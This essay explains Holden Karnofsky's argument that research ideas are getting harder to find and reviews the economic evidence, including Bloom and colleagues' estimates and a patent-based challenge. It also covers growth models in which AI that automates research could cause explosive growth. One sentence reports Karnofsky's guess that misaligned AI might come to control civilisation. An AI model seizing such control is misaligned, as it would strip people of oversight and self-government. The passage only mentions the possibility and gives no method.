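# Karnofsky on ideas getting harder to find and AI that automates research

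## What does Karnofsky's post argue?

*Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"* is a short essay on innovation and economic growth that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 11 January 2022. It starts from the puzzle that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for decades while the usual measures of research progress have not. Karnofsky thinks this is because people find the easier ideas first, so each further idea takes more work. He concludes that science will slow down unless the number of researchers keeps rising or something like advanced AI does the work in their place.

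Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness. He now works at the AI company Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy and on preparing for highly advanced AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's page *Holden Karnofsky*.

The essay is the third in a short series. A week earlier, in *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Karnofsky asked why a far larger and better educated world does not produce more composers, playwrights and scientists as great as those of the past. In a second post, *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, he extended his answer from science to art. In this essay, he draws the practical conclusions.

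### The economics behind the essay

Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If output rises by 3% while the workforce and machinery stay the same, people have found better ways of using them. Economists therefore use total factor productivity, written A, as a rough gauge of the stock of useful ideas. It is rough because productivity also rises when workers move into jobs that suit them better, even if nobody has had a new idea.

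Ideas are central to growth because everybody can use the same idea at once. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), compares a computer with the code for a spreadsheet. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but the spreadsheet only has to be invented once. Economists call goods like the spreadsheet code nonrival. Because ideas are nonrival, a person's income depends on the total stock of ideas and not on the number of ideas per head, so more people looking for ideas makes everyone richer.

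Research productivity measures how well the looking goes. It is the growth rate of A divided by the effective number of researchers, written R, which economists calculate as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. Jones links the quantities in one equation:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is smaller, the speed less than doubles. The exponent β (beta) matters most here because it sets how fast research productivity falls as the stock of ideas, A, grows. If β is 0, ideas are not getting harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers could keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. Jones puts β at roughly 3 for the US economy as a whole, assuming λ is 1. At that value, doubling A cuts research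 productivity to an eighth (two cubed is eight), so keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers.

A rule for long-run growth follows in a couple of steps. For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, which means that the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the loss from harder ideas. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R. A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

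long-run growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R ÷ β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and 1% more researchers every year, A grows by about 0.33% a year. For A to grow by 1% a year, the research workforce would have to grow by 3% a year indefinitely, doubling roughly every 23 years. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because people produce the ideas, but lasting growth needs a growing number of people.

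The rule describes the long run, and how long an economy takes to get there depends heavily on β. Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1%. It takes about 14 years if β is 3 and about 200 years if β is 0.2, his figure for computer chips.

The model also implies that a one-off increase in the number of researchers raises the eventual level of A but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, which matters for all of Karnofsky's recommendations. If the number of researchers triples and β = 3, the stock of ideas ends up about 44% higher than it would have been. Growth speeds up temporarily, then returns to its old rate.

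### Against the "usual story"

Karnofsky argues against the view that our culture has become worse at finding ideas and that we should find out why and fix it. In interviews he cites, the investor Peter Thiel blamed over-regulation and a discouraging history of failure, while the entrepreneur Patrick Collison wondered whether ageing institutions were a cause, though he allowed that discovery might simply be getting harder.

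In the January essay, Karnofsky mostly asserts that this misreads the evidence. He argues for it in the Beethoven post, where he weighs three explanations: there was a golden age when people were better at innovating, critics have bad taste and overrate old work, or innovation is like mining, where the easiest material to reach is taken first. He prefers the third, chiefly because in his charts of acclaimed works and discoveries, output relative to the number of capable people tends to peak early in a field's life and then decline smoothly. If culture were the main cause, he would expect more ups and downs.

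He also doubts that anyone has a plausible mechanism for a golden age. One candidate is that modern academia stifles people who would once have used private wealth to follow their curiosity. But he guesses that a larger share of people could afford to do that today, and that there are more rich patrons to support them, so academia would have to be luring away an enormous number of free spirits to explain the decline. He also sees the same pattern in music and fiction, which have no equivalent of academia. Karnofsky doesn't support his guesses with counts of independent scholars then and now, and he says his case against a golden age isn't conclusive. Both accounts could be partly right, since ideas could be getting harder to find while institutions get worse, and either would reduce research productivity.

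Later the same month, in *Cost disease and civilizational decline*, he criticized a broader version of the usual story, in which expensive hospitals, expensive subway stations and the lack of new Beethovens are all symptoms of one collapse in competence. He called this cherry-picking, arguing that some things have become more expensive for several unrelated reasons while much else has improved.

### Stagnation by default

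Karnofsky argues that if ideas naturally get harder to find, science will slow down unless the number of researchers grows, and he relies on Jones for this claim. He had summarised the 2021 working-paper version of Jones's article in an earlier post, *One Cold Link*, and in the January essay he says that it contains the most important implications of the subject.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones finds that very little of that growth came from the only source that can last.

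| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | No: the share cannot pass 100% |
| More years of schooling | 0.5 | No: lifetimes are finite, and schooling has already levelled off |
| Better use of existing talent and resources | 0.3 | No: the best possible allocation is a ceiling |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No: the share cannot pass 100% |
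| Population growth | 0.3 | Yes, for as long as the population grows |

The third row reflects changes such as the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let people into work they were good at. For the last row, Jones applies the long-run rule again, dividing an assumed labour force growth rate of 1% a year by three. Once the other four sources stop adding to growth, living standards grow by 0.3% a year. Incomes then take more than two centuries to double, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

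Growth in research effort appears to have begun slowing. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003, and by 2.1% a year from then until 2018. Growth slowed by a similar amount in the rich countries of the OECD. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though Jones notes that nobody knows how much Chinese research in those years extended the frontier and how much was catching up to it.

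The 0.3 figure is much less certain than it looks. Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He can observe how much ideas contributed to growth, but he can't use that one number to separate the effect of extra researchers on income from the rise in the share of people doing research. He therefore assumes that 1% more researchers eventually raises income by a third of 1%. Migration studies he cites put the increase between 0.7% and 1.3%, though he suspects those figures are too high because they may partly capture activity moving between regions. If they were right, a population growing at 1% a year would produce about 1% annual income growth, and American growth would by default halve rather than nearly stop. Jones also allows that the temporary sources of growth could last another 50 or even 100 years.

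Karnofsky wrote in his summary that none of these claims are "empirical, settled science". They follow from what he believes are the leading simple models of growth. Even if the estimates of β are well off, any value above zero will produce a slowdown once the research workforce stops growing, but the slowdown's depth and timing are uncertain.

### More people first, better culture second

Karnofsky thinks the three most likely ways to avoid stagnation are population growth, growth in what he calls the "effective population", and artificial intelligence. Cultural and institutional reforms could also help, but he considers them "smaller potatoes" and thinks current discussion focuses on them far too much.

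Karnofsky lists population growth first among the remedies but proposes nothing that would bring it about, and the trend is in the other direction. By 2015–2020, the high-income countries as a group averaged 1.7 births per woman, as did China, while about 2.1 keeps a population stable. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrinks, the equation implies that the stock of ideas, A, slowly approaches a ceiling. With β = 3 and λ = 1 in his formula, ideas growing by 1% a year at the start and researchers declining by 1% a year, A never rises more than 59% above its starting level. Jones calls this the "empty planet" outcome, in which living standards stagnate as the population vanishes.

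Raising the effective population is more promising. Karnofsky uses the term for people with a "decent shot" at being innovators, who have adequate food and schooling and can reach places where others will teach them how innovation works. Lowering barriers for people in poor countries, or for women in male-dominated fields, enlarges this group without requiring more births. Jones makes the same case under the heading of finding new Einsteins. The world has more than 7 billion people but fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two per thousand people. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, roughly a billion. As those two countries and others grow richer, Jones can imagine the number of researchers rising threefold or even sevenfold, which would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%, respectively. If half the gain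 came within a century, he estimates it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

Women are another underused source of inventors. Jones cites the economist Jean-Felix Brouillette, who found from patent records that women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. Jones also points to work showing that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, and that girls and poor children get less of that exposure than boys and richer children with the same maths scores.

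These numbers are large compared with a default of 0.3% a year, and reaching them requires no new technology. But Karnofsky accepts that the share of people with a decent shot can't keep rising forever, which in the long run leaves only overall population growth or "something that creates a similar effect, such as advanced AI".

Karnofsky's claim that culture and institutions matter less is harder to defend than the rest of his argument. Opening science to women and to people in poor countries *is* cultural and institutional reform, as he partly concedes when he says that better institutions could help the effective population grow. He presumably means that reforms that make existing researchers more productive, such as better funding rules or less bureaucracy, matter less. In Jones's model, more productive researchers and more researchers can have the same effect. If λ is 1, doubling what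 each researcher gets done is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, and either produces a one-off rise of about 26% in the stock of ideas when β is 3. Karnofsky's ranking therefore depends on a judgement that the world can multiply its innovators by more than it can multiply their efficiency. He does not argue for this judgement, though it may well be right, given how few people do research today.

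### Mining, credit and copyright

The second half of the essay, which Karnofsky calls softer and more metaphorical, is about how to think of innovators. He says most people picture an innovator conjuring an idea out of thin air, so that the world owes all its enjoyment of the idea to that one person. His example is ScienceHeroes.com, a website that credits scientists with every life their discoveries ever saved. Karnofsky prefers to think of innovators as miners. If one miner hadn't dug up an idea, someone else would have had the chance to, so the innovator's contribution is that the world got the idea sooner.

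To tell the two pictures apart, Karnofsky imagines a clone of Shakespeare working today. People who hold the conjuring picture would expect the clone to become another Shakespeare. Karnofsky guesses that it would have, at best, a career like that of the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin.

The mining picture changes who deserves praise. Being far ahead of one's time seems less praiseworthy, because if an idea lay unused for decades, someone else could have found it in the meantime and nobody would have lost anything. The picture also raises the question of how well people use the ideas they find. Karnofsky playfully suggests that George Lucas might deserve some blame for "mining and mismanaging" Star Wars, since someone else who discovered something similar might have made better films after the first three.

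Karnofsky then turns to copyright. Scientists can cite, extend and often sell things built on other people's ideas, and patents are narrower and expire sooner than copyrights. A novelist who wants to use another writer's characters can only write fan fiction, which brings neither status nor money. Karnofsky would protect artistic works for long enough to make them profitable, then let anyone write sequels or prequels with attribution. He would treat the protection as a necessary evil and drop the notion that artists morally own their ideas.

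The reasoning behind this comes from the preceding post, where Karnofsky argues that audiences enjoy a work less when it resembles something they already know, so every great work leaves later artists with fewer options. Someone writing a space opera today must either avoid the best ideas in Star Wars or copy them furtively and seem stale. A writer free to build on Star Wars openly could be both fresh and recognisable. This appealing idea is in tension with his remark in the same post that sequels are usually worse than the originals, even when the same people make them with more money. He must be hoping that many competing sequels would include some good ones. He does not test this on characters whose copyright has already lapsed, which would be the obvious test case.

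Two weeks later, in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, Karnofsky wrote that he had undersold bad taste as an explanation for the apparent stagnation in art. People who could ignore reputation, he wrote, might find themselves "swimming in impressive art", with no stagnation to explain. He thought this didn't affect the case for needing more innovators in science and technology.

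### How little the essay says about AI

Karnofsky mentions AI in three bullet points. In one he lists it last among the routes out of stagnation, and in another he describes it as a possible substitute for population growth. In the third he writes that something like advanced AI "could cause an explosion in innovation", and that without it we will probably stagnate eventually. He gives no mechanism, date or probability, and doesn't say what such a system would need to be able to do. He had argued at length in his "most important century" series that advanced AI could bring explosive growth this century, but the January essay doesn't make or mention that argument.

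In a reply to readers that same January, Karnofsky guessed that within 50 to 100 years civilisation will probably have come under the control of "digital people, misaligned AI or something even stranger". He thinks science will be slow if nothing of the kind arrives and the supply of new researchers runs out. Someone who reads only the essay could easily mistake this conditional prediction for a gloomy forecast.

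## Are ideas getting harder to find?

Karnofsky's forecast of stagnation depends on β being greater than zero, which means that research productivity falls as ideas accumulate. The best-known evidence for this is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. Karnofsky also relies on Jones's growth accounting.

The four economists test the assumption, common to many growth models, that β is zero and research productivity is therefore constant. If the assumption is right, a government can permanently raise the growth rate by permanently increasing the number of researchers.

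"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures ideas by the growth rate of whatever the research is supposed to improve, such as total factor productivity for the whole economy or bushels per acre for corn. It calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree. This adjustment is needed because pay rises as an economy grows. A laboratory with the same staff costs more every decade, so growth per dollar would fall even if every scientist were as productive as before.

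Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of American researchers rose 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, meaning growth per effective researcher, therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate it halves roughly every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. Most of the fall comes from the increase in researchers and very little from slower growth, so the result is striking only if one expected 23 times as many researchers to produce much faster growth.

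### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Some economists had argued that totals like these are misleading. A larger economy makes more kinds of products, so perhaps the number of researchers working on each product has stayed the same, and each researcher is as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies.

Their most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The economists added up research spending at 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that the effective number of researchers behind each doubling was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971. The journal version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), gives the same figure. The multiple depends on which spending counts as chip research, and the 2017 version's alternative estimates for the industry range from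 8 to 26 times.

The table gives results from the 2017 version. The ranges come from counting the relevant research more narrowly or more broadly, and β is missing where the economists did not measure output as a percentage growth rate.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | about −5 | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
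| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9 to −6.2 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3 to −4.4 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1 to −3.3 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | – |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | −5.1 to −0.6 | – |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2 to −3.7 | – |
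| Sales of listed firms | three decades within 1980–2015 | −11.1 | 1.1 |

Cotton is the clearest exception. Research on better cotton seed became less productive, but cotton research as a whole became modestly more productive if research on herbicides and pesticides is included. Research productivity in drug discovery fell 11-fold from 1970 to 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down fivefold from 1970.

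The productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. The early rise suggests that ideas in a young field can get easier to find for a while. The measure of research effort here is weak because it counts publications. If scientists now write more papers about the same amount of work, research will look less productive than it is.

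The evidence from listed firms is weaker still. Bloom and colleagues treat growth in a firm's sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas, and find that research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. But firms often grow more slowly as they get larger, whether or not ideas are scarce. The results also varied a lot between firms. When growth was measured by sales, research productivity rose at between 12% and 22% of firms, depending on how many decades the data covered.

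All these figures assume that λ is 1. If λ is three quarters, to allow for duplicated work, the economy-wide decline slows from about 5% to 4.1% a year. Cancer research measured by publications then improves slightly, but almost all the other measures still decline.

### Why chips have a low β

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though β is only 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the economy.

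β measures how much research productivity falls for a given amount of progress, not how much it falls each year. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual improvement in the technology. For chips that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or a little over 3.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling reduced research productivity by only about 13%. By contrast, one doubling of total factor productivity, which takes about 46 years at 1.5% growth a year, reduces research productivity by roughly 90%. Chip research became less productive so quickly because density doubled so often. The economists think the industry could sustain this pace because computing is useful almost everywhere, so demand for better chips justified hiring ever more researchers.

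### Karnofsky's count of great works

Karnofsky looked for the same pattern over a longer period and outside technology. Using lists of people whom critics regard as significant in science, art, literature and music, he counted how many there were at each point between 1400 and 1950.

Karnofsky's raw numbers rise over time. When he divides them by total population, science still improves, while art, literature and music stay roughly level, apart from a somewhat better stretch between about 1450 and 1650. The numbers decline only when he divides by the "effective population", which he estimates from trends in literacy, urbanisation, extreme poverty and university education.

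Karnofsky says the details of the estimate hardly matter, because output per person was fairly constant and any allowance for better health and education turns that into a decline. That is true, but it also means the decline is little more than the assumed rise in the share of people able to innovate. One reader, Ben Todd, suggested that perhaps one person in ten million is a top innovator, however many of the others go to school. In that case there would be no decline to explain. Karnofsky finds this hard to believe, because innovation was concentrated in a few places for much of history, which suggests upbringing and surroundings matter a great deal. He is probably right, but we can't work out from this how large the effective population was in 1500.

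Karnofsky used rankings of films, albums, television series and video games for the years after 1950. The adjusted charts again show declines after an early peak, though he says he doesn't "particularly stand behind" them.

His three explanations predict different things. If there was a golden age, some place or period should stand out for reasons other than being early. Ancient Greece is the obvious candidate, since it produced 66 of the 72 significant figures in his data from before 400 BCE. Karnofsky compares the Greeks to the first person to sit down at a jigsaw puzzle, who may make the most noticeable progress without having the best technique. He doubts that Aristotle or Hippocrates would achieve anything comparable today.

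The mining explanation predicts the early peaks in his charts. But Michael Nielsen, another reader, objected that people can open new fields with many easy discoveries, as Alan Turing did with computer science. Karnofsky replied that important new fields are also becoming rarer relative to the number of people who might found them. By his rough count, six of the main natural and formal sciences had reached their modern form by the end of the 1600s, and only three or four have appeared since 1800.

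Bad taste is harder to rule out, and Karnofsky's own data give a good reason to take it seriously. He made the same kind of chart for rankings of the greatest baseball and basketball players, and these also favour the past, although he has little doubt that the standard of play has risen. He called the results ridiculous. Since the method shows a decline in basketball that probably didn't happen, it can't be trusted to show one in music.

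On 25 January 2022, Karnofsky shifted towards bad taste as an explanation, partly because of *Rolling Stone*'s 2004 and 2021 lists of the best songs. Both sets of voters thought that music had peaked decades earlier, but the 2021 voters put the best songs about seven years later than the 2004 voters did, as one would expect if people overrate the music of their youth. Other readers argued that critics can't keep up with everything that artists now produce. Karnofsky thought this was a big part of the explanation but not all of it, because the few new works that still reached the top weren't more acclaimed than the old masterpieces, as they should have been after beating far more competition.

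Karnofsky seems justified in leaving the claim about science and technology alone for the period since the 1930s, where he relies on the economists' data and not on critics. For earlier centuries, his evidence about science has the same weakness as his evidence about art.

### Percentages or amounts

Suppose plant breeders add 1.5 bushels an acre to corn yields every year. That is 1.5% growth when yields are 100 bushels an acre, but only 1% when they reach 150. The later breeders haven't necessarily found less, even though the growth rate is lower.

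An OECD chapter uses these figures to explain the disagreement over units. American corn yields rose by about that amount each year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Ideas therefore became harder to find if growth is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper, questions the use of percentages as the benchmark. Alexey Guzey also criticised the paper, and Karnofsky credits him with exposing some of the confusion about units, though he thinks it doesn't change the larger picture.

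Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The economy-wide decline is smaller in absolute terms, but it is still large. Total factor productivity growing at 1.5% a year nearly triples in 70 years, so a 1% gain at the end of that period adds almost three times as much as a 1% gain at the start. Measured by the absolute amount added, output per researcher fell about 14-fold instead of 41-fold. In the research equation, each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year if β is 1, and a shrinking amount if β is higher. The estimated β is well above 1 for the economy but well below 1 for chips, where a researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip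 as one in 1971.

The economists measure medical progress in absolute numbers rather than percentages, counting approvals for drugs and years of life saved for cancer and heart disease. Even for corn, the answer depends on which research one includes. The OECD chapter refers to agricultural research in general, while Bloom and colleagues find that research on corn yields grew at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. If so, steady gains in bushels mean that each researcher contributed much less over time.

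The economist Thomas Philippon went further in 2022 and proposed that productivity grows by a steady amount each year rather than a steady percentage. The growth rate would then drift towards zero, but people would continue to gain as much each year as their parents did, which is less bleak than the word "stagnation" implies. Still, if a research workforce 23 times as large produces the same yearly gain, each researcher adds less.

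### Weaker researchers or scarcer ideas?

Research productivity can fall without ideas becoming scarcer. The people who are best at research may enter it first, so that the profession takes in less talented people as it grows. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use earnings data to estimate the size of this effect. They conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially and that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity. The effect is temporary, because average ability stops falling for this reason once the share of people in research stops rising.

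Bloom and colleagues anticipated this problem. They base the effective number of researchers on research spending, so less talented researchers count for less if they earn less. How well this works depends on how closely researchers' pay follows their talent for research, which is hard to know.

Self-selection could change Karnofsky's forecast considerably. If it accounted for half of the measured decline, β would be about 1.5 instead of 3, and 1% more researchers each year would sustain growth of about 0.7% a year instead of 0.3%. That is still far below the 2% Americans are used to.

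Bloom and colleagues mention two other possibilities. Established firms may be spending more on research that protects their market position and less on research that improves anything. Or the decline of publicly funded research as a share of the economy may have left everyone with fewer basic discoveries to build on. In either case, there could be as many good ideas left to find as ever, and better policy could recover some of the lost productivity.

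Some direct evidence also supports the mining view. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) found in 2009 that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were getting larger. One would expect both trends if people had to learn more before they could add anything new. But he did not use data to connect these trends to growth in the whole economy.

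### Counting patents

The most serious recent challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They accept that American firms spend far more on research than they used to, while productivity growth has stayed fairly flat. But they object that earlier work compared research directly with growth, without measuring ideas. They use patents to measure ideas, linking them to census records of private American firms from 1977 to 2021.

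They first find that a dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, produces more patents than it used to. The familiar decline in patents per dollar does appear among listed firms, but those firms hold a shrinking share of patents. When the economists instead count citations by other firms, or "breakthrough" patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones, research productivity rises even among listed firms.

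They then look at changes in spending within individual firms. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% later obtained about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. This is a correlation, and something else may have driven both the spending and the patents. After accounting for firms' research, they find a clear long-term decline in patenting in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.

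Finally, Fort and colleagues ask whether patents still matter for growth. Firms whose stock of patents grows faster also tend to increase their sales per worker faster, and this relationship has not weakened. But the growth that patents don't explain has slowed, especially after 2002. They suggest regulation and market structure as possible causes, but say firms may also be learning less from each other's ideas.

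Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as the economists acknowledge. Firms keep many inventions secret, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones nobody patents. Patents are still associated with firms' growth, which is reassuring, but a firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, finds that research raises a firm's productivity more than it did in the 1970s, but that new ideas may also make competitors' technology obsolete faster. If so, each firm could get more from its research while the economy as a whole gained little.

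The patent results are also difficult to treat as a refutation because, in the research equation, the number of new ideas per researcher rises whenever β is below 1. More patents per dollar would therefore be hard to square with a β of 3 but compatible with a β of 0.5, at which ideas are still getting harder to find in the sense that a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth. A β of 0.5 would make a large practical difference, though, because a research workforce growing by 1% a year would then be enough for long-run growth of 2%, and stagnation would be a danger only if the workforce grew more slowly.

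The dispute also affects which remedy to prefer. As the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if falling output per researcher is the main constraint, the remedy is more researchers, human or artificial. If Fort and colleagues are right, more researchers would still help, but much of the slowdown comes from whatever else has held firms back since 2002. Some of that may be regulation, an explanation close to the one Karnofsky set out to reject.

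## How could AI that does research produce explosive growth?

Karnofsky argues that AI could produce explosive growth even though ideas are getting harder to find, if it added researchers faster than the difficulty rises. The human population can no longer grow fast enough to do this. He made the argument in 2021 in *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on Cold Takes, and illustrated its central mechanism with a thought experiment about a copying machine.

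### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes an identical copy of anyone who walks into it. He supposes that anyone could use it as often as they liked, at some cost per copy, and that the copies would be adults with all the skills of the original. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, or take up physics.

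The larger effect is on growth. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output can support more people, who then have more ideas. Karnofsky illustrates the loop with two people who have two units of food between them and one idea each. Each idea doubles the harvest, so there are soon eight units of food and eight people. Each of their eight ideas multiplies the harvest by only 1.5, but together they raise it to 205 units. Growth has sped up even though ideas have become harder to find.

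Karnofsky thinks this loop ran for most of history and made growth accelerate. It broke during the demographic transition, when people in richer societies began having fewer children. Tom Davidson dates the change to around 1880. Most of the economics here comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report Davidson wrote at Karnofsky's prompting while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. After the transition, extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly steady rate. The Duplicator would restore the loop because extra output could again increase the population, and the new people wouldn't need twenty years to grow up.

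### PASTA

AI could play the same role as the hypothetical Duplicator. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, with some writing papers, others designing experiments or checking for errors, and "manager" systems dividing up the work.

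Computers already help researchers, but Karnofsky argues that this doesn't complete the feedback loop, because people still have to do the remaining steps and the number of people grows slowly. With PASTA, better ideas would make AI cheaper to build and run, which would mean more researchers. The systems could also copy themselves for a single task, run at different speeds, or edit themselves to work better. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on AI editing itself, because AI that was only as good as people at producing more AI researchers would be enough.

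He also says that PASTA needn't be "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for AI that can do whatever a human mind can. PASTA is defined by its ability to automate research, so a system that did this brilliantly would count even if it was very bad at comforting patients. But the difference between PASTA and general intelligence is smaller than it sounds, because research involves planning, managing and learning unfamiliar subjects. Karnofsky's sketch includes AI that studies textbooks and brainstorms like a person.

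More importantly, PASTA is also narrower in that it does research but doesn't necessarily grow food, build houses or staff hospitals. Whether research alone is enough to produce explosive growth depends on β.

### A worked example

In a footnote to the Duplicator essay, Karnofsky imagines 100 people who make 100 units of goods in the first year. Making one copy of a person takes 10 units, so 110 people start the second year. The original 100 also have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas grows in proportion to the number of people, productivity grows by 5.5% in the second year, 11% in the eighth and 165% in the seventeenth. The numbers eventually became too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet to handle.

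This version sets β to zero, so ideas never get harder to find. Putting the economy-wide estimate of 3 into the research equation gives:

growth rate of A = 5% × (people ÷ 100) × A^(−3)

Productivity, A, starts at 1. In the second year there are 110 people, which by itself would raise growth to 5.5%. But A has reached 1.05, and 1.05 cubed is about 1.16, so each person contributes less and growth is 4.75%. The table continues the calculation for later years.

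| Year | Copies, β = 0 | Copies, β = 3 | Fixed population, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 4.75% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 11% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 17 | 165% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 | – | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| 40 | – | 42% | 0.7% |

With copies, growth falls for seven years and then rises, whereas with a fixed population it only falls. Growth recovers because more productive people can afford more copies, so the population grows by 10% in the first year but by about 14% in the eighth. From then on, the number of people rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

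By year 30, there are 234 times as many people as at the start, and each contributes about 1/110 as much to the growth rate. Growth is therefore a little over twice its original rate, even though nobody has become better at finding ideas.

The dates mean little, because they depend on the price Karnofsky made up for a copy and his assumption that copies last forever. But such an economy could appear to slow down for years before it took off. Davidson similarly thinks that even if robots could replace every worker, growth might take a few decades to reach 30% a year in the models he studied, because building enough robots takes time.

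### When machines do only the research

The example makes explosive growth easier by assuming that the copies do all the work, making goods as well as having ideas, so a shortage of people never limits output. If AI did only the research, the economy would still depend on a limited number of human workers to make most goods, and that would limit how many AI researchers it could afford.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (the same Charles and Benjamin Jones) work out when growth explodes in such an economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Let κ (kappa) be the share of goods production done by inputs that output can buy more of, such as machines and AI. If machines do all the research and λ is 1, their condition for accelerating growth becomes:

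1/β > 1 − κ

For example, suppose that κ is one third and the stock of ideas, A, doubles. Output doubles directly. The richer economy then builds more machines, which raise output further, though by less each time because the number of workers hasn't changed. Output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−κ)), or about 2.8, so the economy can afford 2.8 times as many machine researchers. But if β is 3, doubling A cuts each researcher's contribution to an eighth, so growth falls to about a third of its earlier rate.

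To avoid this, the economy would need to support eight times as many researchers each time A doubled, which requires a κ of two thirds. If κ stayed at one third, β would have to be below 1.5. So at the economy-wide β, automating research alone would not make growth accelerate. Machines would also have to take over about half of the goods production that people now do. In the Duplicator example, κ is 1 because output can be used to buy everything that production needs, so growth eventually accelerates at any β.

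Jones reaches a similar result. In his model, people make all the goods and machines do a share of research tasks, which he calls α. Long-run growth is then:

growth rate of A = population growth ÷ (β − α)

With 1% population growth and β = 3, the long-run growth rate rises from 0.33% a year to 0.4% if machines do half of the research and to 0.5% if they do all of it, which is faster but not explosive growth.

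If α reaches β, however, growth speeds up so sharply that income becomes infinite in finite time. In Jones's example, β is two thirds, so machines would need to do only two thirds of research tasks. At the chip industry's β of 0.2, they would need to do only a fifth. But the economy-wide β is greater than 1, and α can't exceed 1, so automating research can never produce this result at that β.

Scientists have been automating parts of their work for a century, with computers, lasers and DNA sequencers, but the US growth rate has not risen. Growth might have fallen without these tools, but Jones concludes that the model is at least incomplete. One possible reason growth has not risen is that the tasks machines can't do are bottlenecks.

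Infinite income also requires that new ideas can keep raising productivity without limit. If there is a best possible idea, machines would find it, and after that the economy could grow only by building more machines. Growth might still be very fast, but it would no longer accelerate.

### Can research AI automate everything else?

In a footnote to *A note on historical economic growth* (2021), Karnofsky cites Davidson's report and says he thinks automating research alone would be enough to produce explosive growth. Davidson expects this too, but his equations don't establish it. Using a β of 3, he finds that automating both research and goods production would make growth accelerate even if land and natural resources limited output somewhat, but that automating only one "may not be sufficient".

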